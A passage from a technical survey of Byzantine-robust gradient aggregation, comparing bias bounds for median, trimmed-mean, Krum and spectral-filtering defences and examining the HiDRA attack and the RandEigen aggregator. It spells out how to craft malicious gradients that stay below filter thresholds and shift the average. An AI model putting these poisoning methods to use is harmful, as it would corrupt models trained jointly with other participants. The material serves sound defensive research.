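No rule can have λ below f/(n − f). For minimum-diameter averaging, which was too slow to run with many workers, they prove λ = 2f/(n − f), within a factor of two of this limit. Their values for coordinate-wise rules contain an extra factor,

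Δ = min(2√(n − f), √d).

The trimmed mean has λ = f/(n − f)·Δ and the median has λ = n/(2(n − f))·Δ.

A coordinate-wise median always lies in the smallest box that contains the honest vectors. The box's diagonal can be longer than the distance between any two of these vectors, because different pairs can determine its width in different coordinates. No side can be longer than D, the largest distance between two honest vectors, so the diagonal is at most √d·D, where d is the number of coordinates.

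The number of honest workers, n − f, gives a second limit on the box's diagonal. In each coordinate, the squared width of the box is at most twice the sum of the squared honest deviations from the average. Summing over the coordinates shows that the squared diagonal is at most twice the sum of the n − f squared distances to the average, each of which is at most D². The diagonal is therefore at most √(2(n − f))·D, slightly less than the published limit. A few vectors can make the box very wide in only a few coordinates, however many coordinates there are.

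With 80 honest workers, the cap takes effect above 320 parameters. It reduces Δ from 1,000 to about 18 in the running example. With Gaussian noise, the diagonal is only about 3.4 times the distance between two honest gradients. But the cap limits this ratio, not the bias. The distance between honest gradients still grows like √d, so an attacker can bias the estimate even when training uses few workers.

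Allouah and colleagues later showed that the factor Δ was an artefact of the analysis. A rule with coefficient κ has λ of at most √(κ/2), which lowers the bound on the median's λ from 11.2 to 1.9 in the running example.

The proof of MultiKrum's robustness from 2026 was also not quite the first, because Farhadkhani and colleagues had already bounded λ for the same version of the rule. For m = n − f, they proved

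λ = (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) · f/(n − f).

This also implies a bound on κ*, because the squared distance between two honest vectors is at most 2(n − f) times the total variance. With one Byzantine worker out of 100, the older result gives κ* ≤ 0.08, which is tighter than the 1.33 from the 2026 formula. With 20 Byzantine workers, the 2026 formula gives the tighter bound, 4.4 compared with 46.

### Staying among the honest vectors

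The server could instead require that its output always be a weighted average of honest vectors, with no negative weights. The output would then lie in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. The median satisfies this for a single parameter whenever honest workers are in the majority, but with d parameters the server needs more than (d + 1)f workers to tolerate f malicious ones.

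To see why, suppose there are exactly (d + 1)f workers, with f of them at each corner of a simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle, which has d + 1 corners. Any one of these groups may be Byzantine, so for each corner, the output must lie in the convex hull of the other corners. In a triangle, the output would have to lie on all three sides at once, which is impossible. The same argument works in every dimension.

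With more than (d + 1)f workers, a suitable point always exists, because any d + 1 sets of n − f vectors then have at least one vector in common. Helly's theorem, a result about intersecting convex sets, then guarantees a point in the convex hull of every such set. In the running example, the server would need more than 20 million workers. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, the guarantee holds for at most three parameters.

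The impossibility matters less for training than one might think, because even a perfect estimate of the true gradient can fall outside the convex hull of the honest gradients. With 80 honest workers and a million parameters, the true gradient is about 0.11 away from the nearest point in the hull. Requiring a small bias is less strict than requiring the estimate to lie in the hull, and more useful.

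### From bias to a floor on the gradient

The earlier results on a fixed bias assumed bowl-shaped losses, but a bias can stop progress on other losses too. Let L limit how fast the gradient of the loss Q can change as the parameters move, and let the learning rate be 1/L. If the honest workers compute exact gradients on their own data, one step gives

new loss ≤ old loss − (‖∇Q‖² − bias²)/(2L),

where Q is the average loss of the honest workers. The loss is certain to fall only while the gradient is longer than the bias. Below that length, the attacker may be able to push the loss back up.

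Allouah and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a whole training run, even when the loss is non-convex. Let G² again be an upper limit on the total variance of the honest gradients, which here comes only from heterogeneity. After T rounds, the server selects the model at which the aggregated gradient was shortest. At that model,

‖∇Q‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L·(initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T.

The last term vanishes as training continues, but 4κG² remains. The paper also cites a lower bound of order (f/n)·G² for every learning algorithm. Since the trimmed mean has κ* = f/(n − 2f), it matches this bound up to a constant when well under half of the workers are Byzantine. Nearest-neighbour mixing brings Krum and the two medians to the same order.

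The example of 80 zeros and 20 ones shows why heterogeneity creates a floor. If these are exact gradients from 100 hospitals, the 20 ones may come from an attacker or from honest hospitals with unusual patients. Exact gradients have no sampling noise, so larger batches cannot distinguish the two cases, and the server does not know which average loss to minimise.

In the running example, suppose the differences of length 1 come from local data instead of sampling noise. The trimmed mean's bias is then at most 0.58, and the loss is certain to fall only while the true gradient is longer than 0.58. Its length is 0.1, so the theorem no longer guarantees progress. If all the workers held the same data and computed exact gradients, G would be zero and there would be no floor.

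Sampling noise can also create a floor, as in the earlier example with a fixed bias, but the workers can reduce it. Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse workers that use momentum, averaging over more steps and using a smaller learning rate when training runs are longer. This brings the honest vectors closer together, and the bound on the expected squared gradient falls to zero like 1/√T for any f < n/2, assuming that all workers draw from the same distribution. For workers with different data, Allouah and colleagues prove a similar bound whose noise term also falls like 1/√T, but a term of 36κG² remains.

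These constants are too large to predict how well a trained model will perform, and κ does not reliably rank the rules either. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and gave the workers very different mixes of digits. Without attackers, the network reached 98% accuracy. Under the worst of five attacks on each rule, accuracy fell to 10% for Krum, 19% for the coordinate-wise median, 27% for the trimmed mean and 58% for the geometric median. The trimmed mean did much worse than the geometric median even though its coefficient is of the best possible order. Mixing still improved the trimmed mean's accuracy, and Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain why.

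## How can the error be made independent of dimension?

A server can remove the factor of √d by examining how all the vectors vary together, instead of checking one coordinate or one distance at a time. To move the average far, false vectors must add unusual variance in the direction of the move, and the server can measure that variance without knowing which vectors are false.

### The variance argument

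Suppose a fraction ε of the vectors are false, and they have moved the average a distance δ from the honest average. The honest vectors contribute nothing to this move, so the false ones must lie, on average, δ/ε from the honest average in that direction. The variance in that direction is then

(1 − ε)·(variance among honest vectors) + ε·(variance among false vectors) + ε(1 − ε)·(δ/ε)².

Variances cannot be negative, so the total is at least (1 − ε)δ²/ε, or about δ²/ε when ε is small. Now let Λ be the largest variance of the received vectors in any direction. Rearranging gives

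δ ≤ √(ε/(1 − ε)) · √Λ.

If Λ is small, the plain average therefore has a small bias, whatever the attacker sent. If the server can discard vectors until Λ is at most a constant times λ, the largest directional variance of the honest vectors alone, the bias is of order √ε·√λ. This is the same order as the unavoidable error for noise with bounded variance. As with the trimmed mean, mistakenly discarding a fraction η of the honest vectors moves their average by at most √(η/(1 − η))·√λ.

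In the running example, 20 false vectors, each shifted by 0.5 in the same direction, pass a distance test and move the average by 0.1. They create a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04 along that direction, while the variance of the honest gradients there is 0.000001.

### Spectral filtering step by step

Spectral filtering turns the argument into an algorithm:

1. Compute the average of the remaining vectors and the direction v in which they vary most.
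2. If the variance along v is below a threshold, return the average.
3. Otherwise, score each vector by its squared distance from the average along v, remove vectors with high scores, and go back to step 1.

The five vectors from the first section, with (12, −8) as the false one, average (4, 0) and vary most along a line that slopes down to the right at about 44 degrees.

| Vector | Position along v, relative to the average | Score |
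|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −3.6 | 12.7 |
| (1, 3) | −4.2 | 18.0 |
| (2, 0) | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| (5, 4) | −2.1 | 4.3 |
| (12, −8) | 11.3 | 128.0 |

The average score is 33, which is the variance along v. The honest vectors have a variance of at most 4.8 in any direction, so suppose the server uses a threshold of 6. Since 33 exceeds this, the server removes the vector with the highest score. The other four are within the threshold, so it returns their average, (2, 2), which is the honest average.

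If the false vector is (0, 0) instead, the largest variance is only 5.1, so the server keeps all five vectors and returns (1.6, 1.6), with a bias of 0.57. None of the robust rules in the earlier table did as well against this vector. But with a threshold of 5, the server would have removed the honest (5, 4), which has the highest score, and had the same bias as MultiKrum, 1.60.

Setting the threshold is also difficult in practice. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a direct implementation of the original filter often removed no outliers on realistic data because its constants were too conservative. They tuned the threshold empirically instead.

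No filter can guarantee that it removes only false vectors, but Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that limits how many honest ones are lost. It sets all but the εn highest scores to zero and removes each vector with probability proportional to its score. When the variance along v is well above the honest level, the false vectors account for at least half of the total score, so the filter removes at least as many false vectors as honest ones in expectation. Because there are only εn false vectors to remove, the number of honest vectors lost stays within a small multiple of εn throughout, with probability at least two thirds.

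An attacker can place a few decoy gradients far from the average on both sides, so that the direction of greatest variance is unrelated to the real shift. The server then needs only an extra round to remove the decoys and recompute that direction.

### Stability of the honest vectors

The filter can work only if the honest vectors do not themselves look suspicious. The usual requirement is stability. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s in every direction and the true gradient is g. A set S of honest vectors is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every unit vector v and every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of S,

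1. the average of ⟨v, x − g⟩ over the subset lies between −δs and δs, and
2. the average of ⟨v, x − g⟩² lies between (1 − δ²/ε)s² and (1 + δ²/ε)s².

The definition covers every large subset because the standard statistical model lets the attacker see all the vectors before choosing which to replace. In distributed training, the Byzantine workers are often fixed in advance, but the filter may still delete honest vectors, so it is still useful to cover every large subset.

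If the honest set is stable and ε is small enough, filtering returns an estimate that differs from the true gradient by at most order δs. For noise with bounded variance, δ is of order √ε. The term δ²/ε is then a constant, so the condition on the variance is little more than an upper limit.

Gaussian noise allows a smaller δ, of order ε√log(1/ε). With 1% Byzantine workers, δ²/ε is about 0.05, ignoring constants, so the server must be able to predict the variance of honest gradients in every direction to within about 5%. A server that knows this variance can treat a much smaller excess over it as evidence of an attack. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the error is then of order δ + √(ε·excess), in units of s, where the excess is the largest measured variance minus the expected variance.

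These guarantees require many vectors. For bounded variance, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) require on the order of (d/ε)·log d, which is five million workers in the running example even without the logarithm. With only 80 honest workers, stability fails because the honest average is about 0.11, or 112s, from the true gradient, while stability allows a distance of at most δs, or about 0.45s.

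### From the Tukey median to efficient algorithms

Statisticians had long known that an error independent of dimension was possible, but not how to compute an estimate that achieves it. The depth of a point is the smallest number of vectors that any hyperplane through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. For Gaussian noise, its error is of order εs, which is the best possible. However, computing it is NP-hard, and the heuristics that approximate it become less accurate as the dimension grows.

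The Tukey median does not have near-optimal bias for all noise of bounded variance, although Choudhary et al. and Lee et al. list it among the rules that do. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, which can lie a standard deviation from the average even when ε is tiny.

Two groups independently found efficient methods in 2016. Lai and colleagues repeatedly split the space in half. They first remove or damp extreme outliers, which limits the total variance the attacker can add. The attacker therefore cannot inflate the variance in most directions, so the plain average is accurate in the half of the space where the vectors vary least. The algorithm repeats this process in the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. The error still includes a factor of √log d, which is about 3.7 for a million parameters. Their implementation took a couple of seconds on a laptop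 for 5,000 vectors with 500 coordinates.

Diakonikolas and five colleagues removed this factor too, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. They introduced the filter and a second method, which uses convex optimisation to weight the vectors so that their weighted variance is not unusually large in any direction. The optimisation is slow, and later work mostly built on the filter. Projecting onto the direction of greatest variance was an older step, which Diakonikolas and Kane trace to research on learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted data. The error in that research still grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

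*Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (Hopkins, Li and Zhang, 2020) treats filtering as a repeated game. In each round the algorithm finds the direction of greatest variance and lowers the weight of each vector in proportion to its score. A cap of 1/((1 − ε)n) on each weight prevents a few vectors from dominating. Standard no-regret results guarantee that the weights do nearly as well over all rounds as the best fixed weights. Equal weights on the honest vectors would have given a small variance in every round, so the algorithm must reach a small variance in at least one. It returns the weighted average from the round with the smallest variance.

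Sum-of-squares methods use more information about the noise. Kothari and Steurer (2017), in *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares*, look for a set of vectors that differs from the received set in only a fraction ε of its vectors and whose higher moments are suitably bounded. Any such set overlaps heavily with the honest one, and because both have bounded moments, their averages must be similar. Searching for the set directly is intractable, so the algorithm solves a relaxed problem in which short algebraic proofs, written as sums of squares, certify the moment bounds.

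The table compares the methods up to constants. Errors are in units of √λ, and running times leave out most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Honest noise | Error | Vectors needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tukey median | Gaussian | ε | d/ε² | NP-hard |
| Filtering | bounded variance | √ε | (d/ε)·log d | nd² |
| No-regret, fastest version | bounded variance | √ε | (d/ε)·log d | nd·log(1/ε) |
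| Sum-of-squares | certified bound on the k-th moment | ε^(1 − 1/k) | a power of d that grows with k | polynomial |

The running times for filtering and the no-regret method come from Hopkins and colleagues, who credit the fastest version to earlier work from 2019. Choudhary and colleagues and Lee and colleagues give much higher figures, including (n + d³)·d for the no-regret method. In the running example, that figure would be 10²⁴ operations, compared with 10¹⁴ for nd² and about 10⁸ for nd·log(1/ε), before logarithmic factors. Lee and colleagues overlook the 2019 result when they describe their RandEigen as the first rule of this kind with nearly linear running time.

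With few workers, the server can find the exact direction of greatest variance with fairly little computation. That direction is a combination of the n vectors' deviations from their average, so the server can compute it from the vectors' inner products. For 100 workers and a million parameters, this takes about 10¹⁰ operations, the same order as computing Krum's distances.

Most of the proofs cover only small Byzantine fractions. Hopkins and colleagues assume at most 10% in their main theorem, and Lee and colleagues assume less than 1/12, so neither covers the 20% in the running example. Other versions tolerate any fraction below half, but their error bounds grow at different rates near that limit. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, prove an optimal error bound of order √(ε/(1 − 2ε)). Ignoring constants, this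 is about 2.1 with 45% Byzantine workers, while the bounds they cite for two filters are about 6.7 and 21.

### Filtering gradients

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) brought these methods into training in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*. They observed that the true gradient is the mean of the gradients of individual examples, so any robust estimator of a mean can replace the average in gradient descent. Earlier robust statistics had usually changed the loss function instead, which often led to problems that nobody could solve efficiently.

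*Sever*, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), filters after training instead of during it. The algorithm fits a model to all the data, computes every example's gradient at the fitted parameters, and scores the examples along the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then removes some of the highest-scoring examples and refits the model, repeating until the filter finds nothing more to remove. If the honest gradients have variance at most λ in every direction and their average is accurate enough, the true gradient at the final model has length of order √(ελ), plus the error of the fitting procedure.

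On a spam dataset with 1% corrupted examples, the test error was 7.4% with *Sever*, between 13.4% and 20.5% with other outlier detectors, and 3% without corruption. *Sever*'s advantage was much smaller on a drug-design dataset with 10% corruption, where its squared error was 1.42 and the best alternative's was 1.51.

These datasets had fewer than twice as many examples as parameters, far below the order of d/ε that the theory requires. Filtering can evidently help even where its guarantees don't apply. But a dataset of thousands of examples still gives a filter much more data than a few dozen gradients from workers.

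### Few workers and many parameters

The variance argument holds for any number of vectors, but with few workers the honest gradients themselves have a large variance in some directions. For n honest gradients with equal Gaussian noise, the largest directional variance of the sample is about

s² · (1 + √(d/n))².

The formula follows from a standard bound on random matrices that *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses. With 100 gradients and a million parameters, it gives 0.01, ten thousand times the true variance of 0.000001. This is because each noise vector has length 1, so it alone contributes 1/100 to the variance along its own direction. For the 80 honest gradients alone, the formula gives 0.013.

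The bound √ε·√λ therefore has to use λ = 0.01. Ignoring constants, this gives a bias of 0.045, compared with 0.45 for a bound based on the total variance. The bound shrinks by a factor of √n = 10, although √d is 1,000.

The n − f honest gradients vary in at most n − f − 1 directions, so for any filter, replacing their total variance with their largest directional variance can improve a bound on the bias by a factor of at most √(n − f − 1), which is 8.9 here. Gaucher and colleagues cite the Covariance-Agnostic Filter, whose squared bias is at most of order f/(n − 2f) times the largest directional variance. They write that this kind of guarantee may improve on the usual one by a factor of √d, but the full improvement would require more honest workers than parameters.

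The next table shows how the bound changes with the number of workers if ε stays at 0.2 and the noise per worker does not change. For simplicity, it applies the formula to all n workers.

| Workers | Largest directional variance of the sample | Bias bound with filtering | Bias bound from total variance | Sampling error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 0.0049 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
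| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 0.0009 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.0001 |

When parameters greatly outnumber workers, the bound with filtering is a little under half the average's sampling error, and both fall like 1/√n. The bound levels off only when there are more workers than parameters. Below that point, it depends on the total number of examples the workers process per round, because s² is inversely proportional to the batch size. Quadrupling the number of workers therefore helps as much as quadrupling the batch size, whereas only larger batches reduce a bound based on total variance.

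#### A check against published results

Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, analyse this situation directly. Their workers hold few examples each compared with the number of parameters, and the server filters the gradients every round. With N examples in total and f Byzantine workers, they prove that the final parameters are within order

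√(f/N) + √(d/N)

of the best ones, assuming that the true loss is strongly convex. Without any attack, the best possible error is already of order √(d/N).

We can compare this with the running example by measuring the noise of a single example in units of its standard deviation per direction. The terms then correspond to √ε·s, or 0.00045, and s√(d/n), or 0.1. The reasoning above gives a bias of √ε·s·(1 + √(d/n)), which is 0.00045 plus 0.045. The results agree up to constants because 0.045 is smaller than the sampling error of 0.1.

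Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, obtain a bound of the same form for unequal noise. Apart from a term for the probability of failure, it is

√(tr Σ · log r / n) + √(ελ),

where λ is the largest directional variance of the underlying distribution and r is the effective dimension. The term with ε looks free of dimension, but again the other term covers the extra bias that comes from having few samples.

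Ignoring an error smaller than the sampling error is reasonable for a single estimate. It is also reasonable in Su and Xu's setting, where the workers reuse all their data every round, so the sampling error never averages out. But when the workers draw fresh batches every round, a steady bias of 0.045 outgrows the accumulated sampling noise after about five rounds.

#### What the filter achieves in the example

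The constants matter because the true gradient has length only 0.1. If the server's threshold equals the honest gradients' largest variance, 0.013, the attacker can shift each of the 20 false vectors by about 0.28 without triggering the filter, which moves the average by 0.056. The model then still steps in the right direction, but a little under half as far as it should. But Choudhary and colleagues give thresholds between about 4.5 and 9 times the honest variance, which let the attacker move the average by 0.12 to 0.17, enough to reverse the step. With plain averaging after a distance check, the attacker could move it by 0.2.

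A server with more information about the noise could do better. If the noise were exactly Gaussian and equal in every direction, 100 honest gradients would have nearly the same variance, between 0.0098 and 0.0102, in each of the directions they span. The server could then detect an excess variance of 0.001, but real gradient noise is unlikely to be so regular.

Unequal noise brings the sample closer to the underlying distribution. In the earlier example with an effective dimension of 200, the largest directional variance is 0.005 for the underlying distribution and about 0.03 for a sample of 80 honest gradients, only six times as large. The bound on the bias is then about 0.08, which is worse than with equal noise but only about two and a half times the bound with unlimited workers.

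A few unusually noisy honest gradients can also inflate the sample's variance. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* and *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) handle this by proving that a large subset of the honest vectors is well behaved and treating the rest like false ones.

Other assumptions can make a bound look less dependent on dimension than it is. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that if no gradient is longer than C, the expected largest directional variance of the honest sample is at most C², for any number of workers and parameters. In the running example, C would have to be about 1, so this bound is no tighter than the total variance and is nearly 80 times the actual largest directional variance. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy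 Guarantees* (2022) assumes a bound only on the largest directional variance, and notes that bounding the total variance is a stronger assumption.

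## Do practical implementations keep that guarantee?

The first implementations lost the guarantee because they did not filter whole gradients. Spectral filtering requires finding the direction of greatest variance among all d parameters, and the textbook method starts by building the d × d covariance matrix. For a million parameters, that matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up about 4 terabytes. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that one processor core needs 150 seconds to find this direction for 10,000 parameters. The time grows like d³, so one search over a million parameters would take nearly five years.

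### Filtering in blocks

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cuts each layer of the network into blocks of 1,000 parameters, filters each block separately and joins the results. A model with a million parameters then needs 1,000 searches of about 10⁹ operations each, a millionth of the original total. In tests with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, block-wise versions of filtering and the no-regret method did well against every attack tried, while each of the older rules failed against at least one.

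The saving comes at a price. Different blocks contain different parameters, so their squared errors add up:

total bias² = b₁² + … + b_c².

If each of c blocks has error b, the total error is √c·b, or about 32 times b for 1,000 blocks. The attacker does not have to divide its effort, because the same false vectors can attack every block at once. Zhu and colleagues mentioned a similar increase, writing that K groups raise the "sample complexity" by √K. They probably meant the error. Error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting a √K increase takes K times as many examples.

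The real cost depends on the thresholds. By the variance argument, the bias in block i is at most √(ε/(1 − ε))·√Λᵢ, where Λᵢ is the threshold in that block. Over all the blocks, this gives

total bias ≤ √(ε/(1 − ε)) · √(Λ₁ + … + Λ_c),

so the sum of the block thresholds replaces the single threshold for whole vectors. The table applies this to the running example, with each threshold equal to the variance that honest gradients show by chance. As before, it ignores constants.

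| Workers | Bias bound, whole vectors | Bias bound, blocks of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | 0.019 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.015 | 16 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 29 |

The penalty approaches the full √c only when workers far outnumber parameters. With 100 workers, even a single block has ten times as many parameters as workers, so its chance variance is already roughly proportional to its size. The chance variances of the blocks therefore add up to little more than that of the whole vectors.

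Splitting the gradient into blocks loosens the bound more when the noise is unequal. In the earlier example, 100 directions hold half of the variance. Suppose each direction is a single parameter in a different block. With 100 workers, the bound is about 0.08 for whole vectors and 0.32 for blocks with individual thresholds. If the server uses the noisiest block's threshold everywhere, the bound rises to 1.0, because the attacker can shift the quiet blocks as far as the noisy ones. A simple distance check followed by averaging would limit the attacker to 0.2. Zhu and colleagues used one variance setting for all blocks, 10⁻⁵ in most of their tests.

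### HiDRA

Choudhary and colleagues designed HiDRA to use all the room below these thresholds. In each block, the attacker computes the honest average m, and all its workers send

m − z·m/‖m‖, with z = √( (Λ − λ) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²) ).

Here Λ is the filter's threshold and λ is the largest honest variance in any block. This value of z raises the variance along m to just under the threshold, so the filter removes nothing and returns the plain average, which has moved a distance εz against the honest update. The formula slightly overstates the variance that the false vectors create, so the attacker could move the average a few percent further.

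The tests used the settings of Zhu and colleagues, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, identically distributed data, blocks of 1,000 parameters and a threshold of √20 × 10⁻⁵. With these settings, the attacker shifts each block by about 0.003. The MNIST network has 320,000 parameters in 320 blocks, so the total shift is about 0.05. Choudhary and colleagues measured the bias in round 10 of training and found it grew like √d, very close to their prediction.

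The next table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under block-wise filtering. The attacker with partial knowledge saw only the honest updates of its own 20 clients.

| Dataset | Parameters | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,700,000 | 62 | 26 |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points in the same setting. The no-regret method did no better than filtering on the first two datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it would have taken several days to train one model.

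Fewer malicious clients did less damage on some datasets. With 10% malicious clients, the drop on CIFAR-10 was a little over 20 points. On Fashion-MNIST, however, 5% still caused a drop of about 74%. The bias formula partly explains the large drop at 5%, because cutting the malicious share from 20% to 5% only halves the bias.

One of the older attacks, Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean, showed that the filter can also be too slow. The filter detected every false vector, but it removed them one at a time and searched for a new top direction after each removal. This slowed training so much that Choudhary and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds. An attacker can therefore delay training even with vectors that the filter is certain to reject.

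HiDRA clearly defeats block-wise filtering as implemented in practice. But the fact that the bias grows like √d does not show that filtering whole vectors would have avoided the problem. With 100 workers and equal noise, the largest variance of the honest sample grows almost in proportion to d, so the bias of a whole-vector filter would also grow like √d. In the running example, with thresholds at √20 times the honest variance, the attacker could move the average by about 0.15 under block-wise filtering, not much more than the 0.12 under whole-vector filtering.

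The loose common threshold may have mattered more than the blocks. Lee and colleagues plotted HiDRA's vectors along the two directions of greatest variance and found that they lay far outside the honest ones. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is not stealthy and that a specialised defence could detect it.

### Is the computing cost unavoidable?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental to robust aggregation. They consider inputs in which the honest vectors are Gaussian and the false ones form two equal groups, each at distance √d along one of two perpendicular directions. The direction of greatest variance is roughly the difference between those two directions. A good aggregator's output differs from the plain average along the false vectors, so comparing the two outputs reveals those vectors and therefore the direction of greatest variance. Such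 an aggregator cannot be much faster than the best method for finding that direction on these inputs.

However, the server can easily find the false vectors in these inputs by repeatedly picking a vector at random and computing its inner product with all the others. Two false vectors in the same group have an inner product of about d, while for all other pairs it is at most of order √d. If 20% of the vectors are false, the server needs about 15 picks on average to find both groups, and each pick takes nd operations. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a fast aggregator.

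Choudhary and colleagues themselves put the cost of approximate methods at order n²d in two footnotes. With 100 workers this is modest, and the exact method based on inner products costs no more. Let a be the average of all the received vectors, and let K be the n × n matrix with entries

K_ij = ⟨gᵢ − a, gⱼ − a⟩.

The top eigenvector u of K, scaled to length 1, satisfies K·u = nΛ·u, where Λ is the largest variance of the received vectors in any direction. The score of vector i along the direction of largest variance is nΛ·uᵢ². In the five-vector example, nΛ is 165 and the false vector has uᵢ² = 0.776, so its score is 128.

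The server never has to compute the direction. It needs the inner products only once, because removing a vector deletes a row and a column from their matrix before recentring. Each later round takes about n³ operations, or a million for 100 clients. Filtering whole gradients was therefore feasible in all the experiments of that size, and cutting the gradients into blocks was unnecessary.

With many thousands of workers, the n² factor in the running time makes aggregation slow. Zhu and colleagues noted that two algorithms from 2019 reduce the time to about nd without increasing the error. Choudhary and colleagues decided against both. The running time of one includes a factor of 1/ε⁶, about 16,000 at ε = 0.2, and the algorithm relies on an optimisation solver that they could not find for high dimensions. The analysis of the other assumes that the server knows how many directions the attacker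 has corrupted. These are reasonable practical objections, but they do not show that the n² running time is unavoidable.

A whole-vector filter also needs a stopping rule. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, give one that requires an upper limit on f but no variance threshold. Their Covariance bound-Agnostic Filter (CAF) starts with equal weights and repeatedly lowers each vector's weight in proportion to its score. It records the average from the step where the largest variance was lowest, and returns that average once the total weight falls below n − 2f.

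In the running example, 20 identical false vectors could move CAF's output by about 0.056. If they were further out, removing them would lower the largest variance, and CAF would return the honest average. CAF therefore does as well here as a filter whose threshold equals the honest variance, which the server would not normally know.

### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues took a different route to filtering whole vectors. Their aggregator, RandEigen, works as follows:

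1. Multiply every gradient by a random matrix that shortens it from d numbers to k = 100·log d. For a million parameters, k is about 1,400.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance among the short vectors by power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by their covariance matrix.
3. If the largest variance has changed by less than one part in 100,000 since the last round, stop. Otherwise, remove each vector with a probability proportional to its distance from the average along that direction, always including the furthest one, and return to step 2.
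4. Average the original gradients of the workers that remain.

Step 1 relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a random projection to a few thousand dimensions or fewer approximately preserves all pairwise distances. Projecting the gradients of n workers from d dimensions to k takes about ndk operations, while computing the exact inner products takes about n²d. The projection therefore saves time only when there are more than k workers. With 100 workers and a million parameters, it takes about 14 times as many operations as the exact method.

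Lee and colleagues compared RandEigen with block-wise filtering. They ran HiDRA with 20% malicious clients on two image tasks and a sentence sentiment task, for which they trained BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters. The table shows the final accuracy.

| Task | RandEigen, no attack | RandEigen | Block-wise filtering | Block-wise no-regret | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
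| MNIST | 94.5% | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 92.5% | 92.7% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 44.8% |

The block-wise methods did about as badly as plain averaging, as expected if they removed nothing. RandEigen was also faster on MNIST, taking 2.1 seconds per step compared with 37.5 for block-wise filtering. Its reported speed advantage on BERT is less reliable because the two block-wise times under HiDRA match the MNIST times to the hundredth of a second, although BERT has about 500 times as many parameters. Someone may have copied them by mistake.

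Lee and colleagues say RandEigen succeeds because it does not use blocks and because it has no fixed threshold for the attacker to aim at. The experiment does not test these two reasons separately. In the running example, an attack tuned to block thresholds of √20 times the honest variance would shift each false vector by 0.76 in total. The variance along that shift is 0.092, seven times the largest honest variance, so a whole-vector filter with the same kind of threshold would also detect the attack.

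An attacker who knew that the server used RandEigen would keep the variance created by the 20 false vectors within the range that honest gradients produce by chance. RandEigen could not then detect the false vectors, but they could still move the average as far as they could under CAF. HiDRA was the only attack in these tests that targeted spectral filtering, and it targeted the block-wise version. No attack designed for RandEigen seems to have appeared by late 2026, so its resistance to one is unknown.

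Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, tested whether a server could use RandEigen to remove updates from clients that trained on watermarked text. The watermark was a hidden statistical signal that could later prove a client's contribution. Thirty clients fine-tuned language models with up to 410 million parameters. RandEigen removed over 90% of the watermarked updates, but about half of all the updates it removed came from other clients. When nine clients used watermarks, these rates imply that it also discarded the updates of about eight of the other 21 clients in a typical round.

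The wasted work had little effect on the model, whose final loss rose by at most 0.34%. But every client in this experiment was honest, and the filter excluded some of them because their data were unusual. The filter's choice of clients depended on that difference. When all clients used synthetic text and the watermark did not bias word choice, about 60% of the watermarked updates survived. Of the updates removed, 93% came from clients without a watermark, which is what random removal would produce, since 28 of the 30 clients had none.

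### What the proof guarantees

For ε below 1/12, the theorem of Lee and colleagues states that the expected bias is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · √λ,

where λ is the largest directional variance of the clean vectors. The factor in front of √λ is about 116 at ε = 1/12, 188 at 5% and 903 at 1%. It grows as the attacker gets weaker, whereas the best possible error shrinks like √ε. This happens because the proof treats a vector as an outlier only if it lies further from the mean than a distance proportional to 1/ε. For any fixed ε the bound is a constant times √λ, so it is formally independent of dimension, but "near-optimal", as the paper describes it, is too generous.

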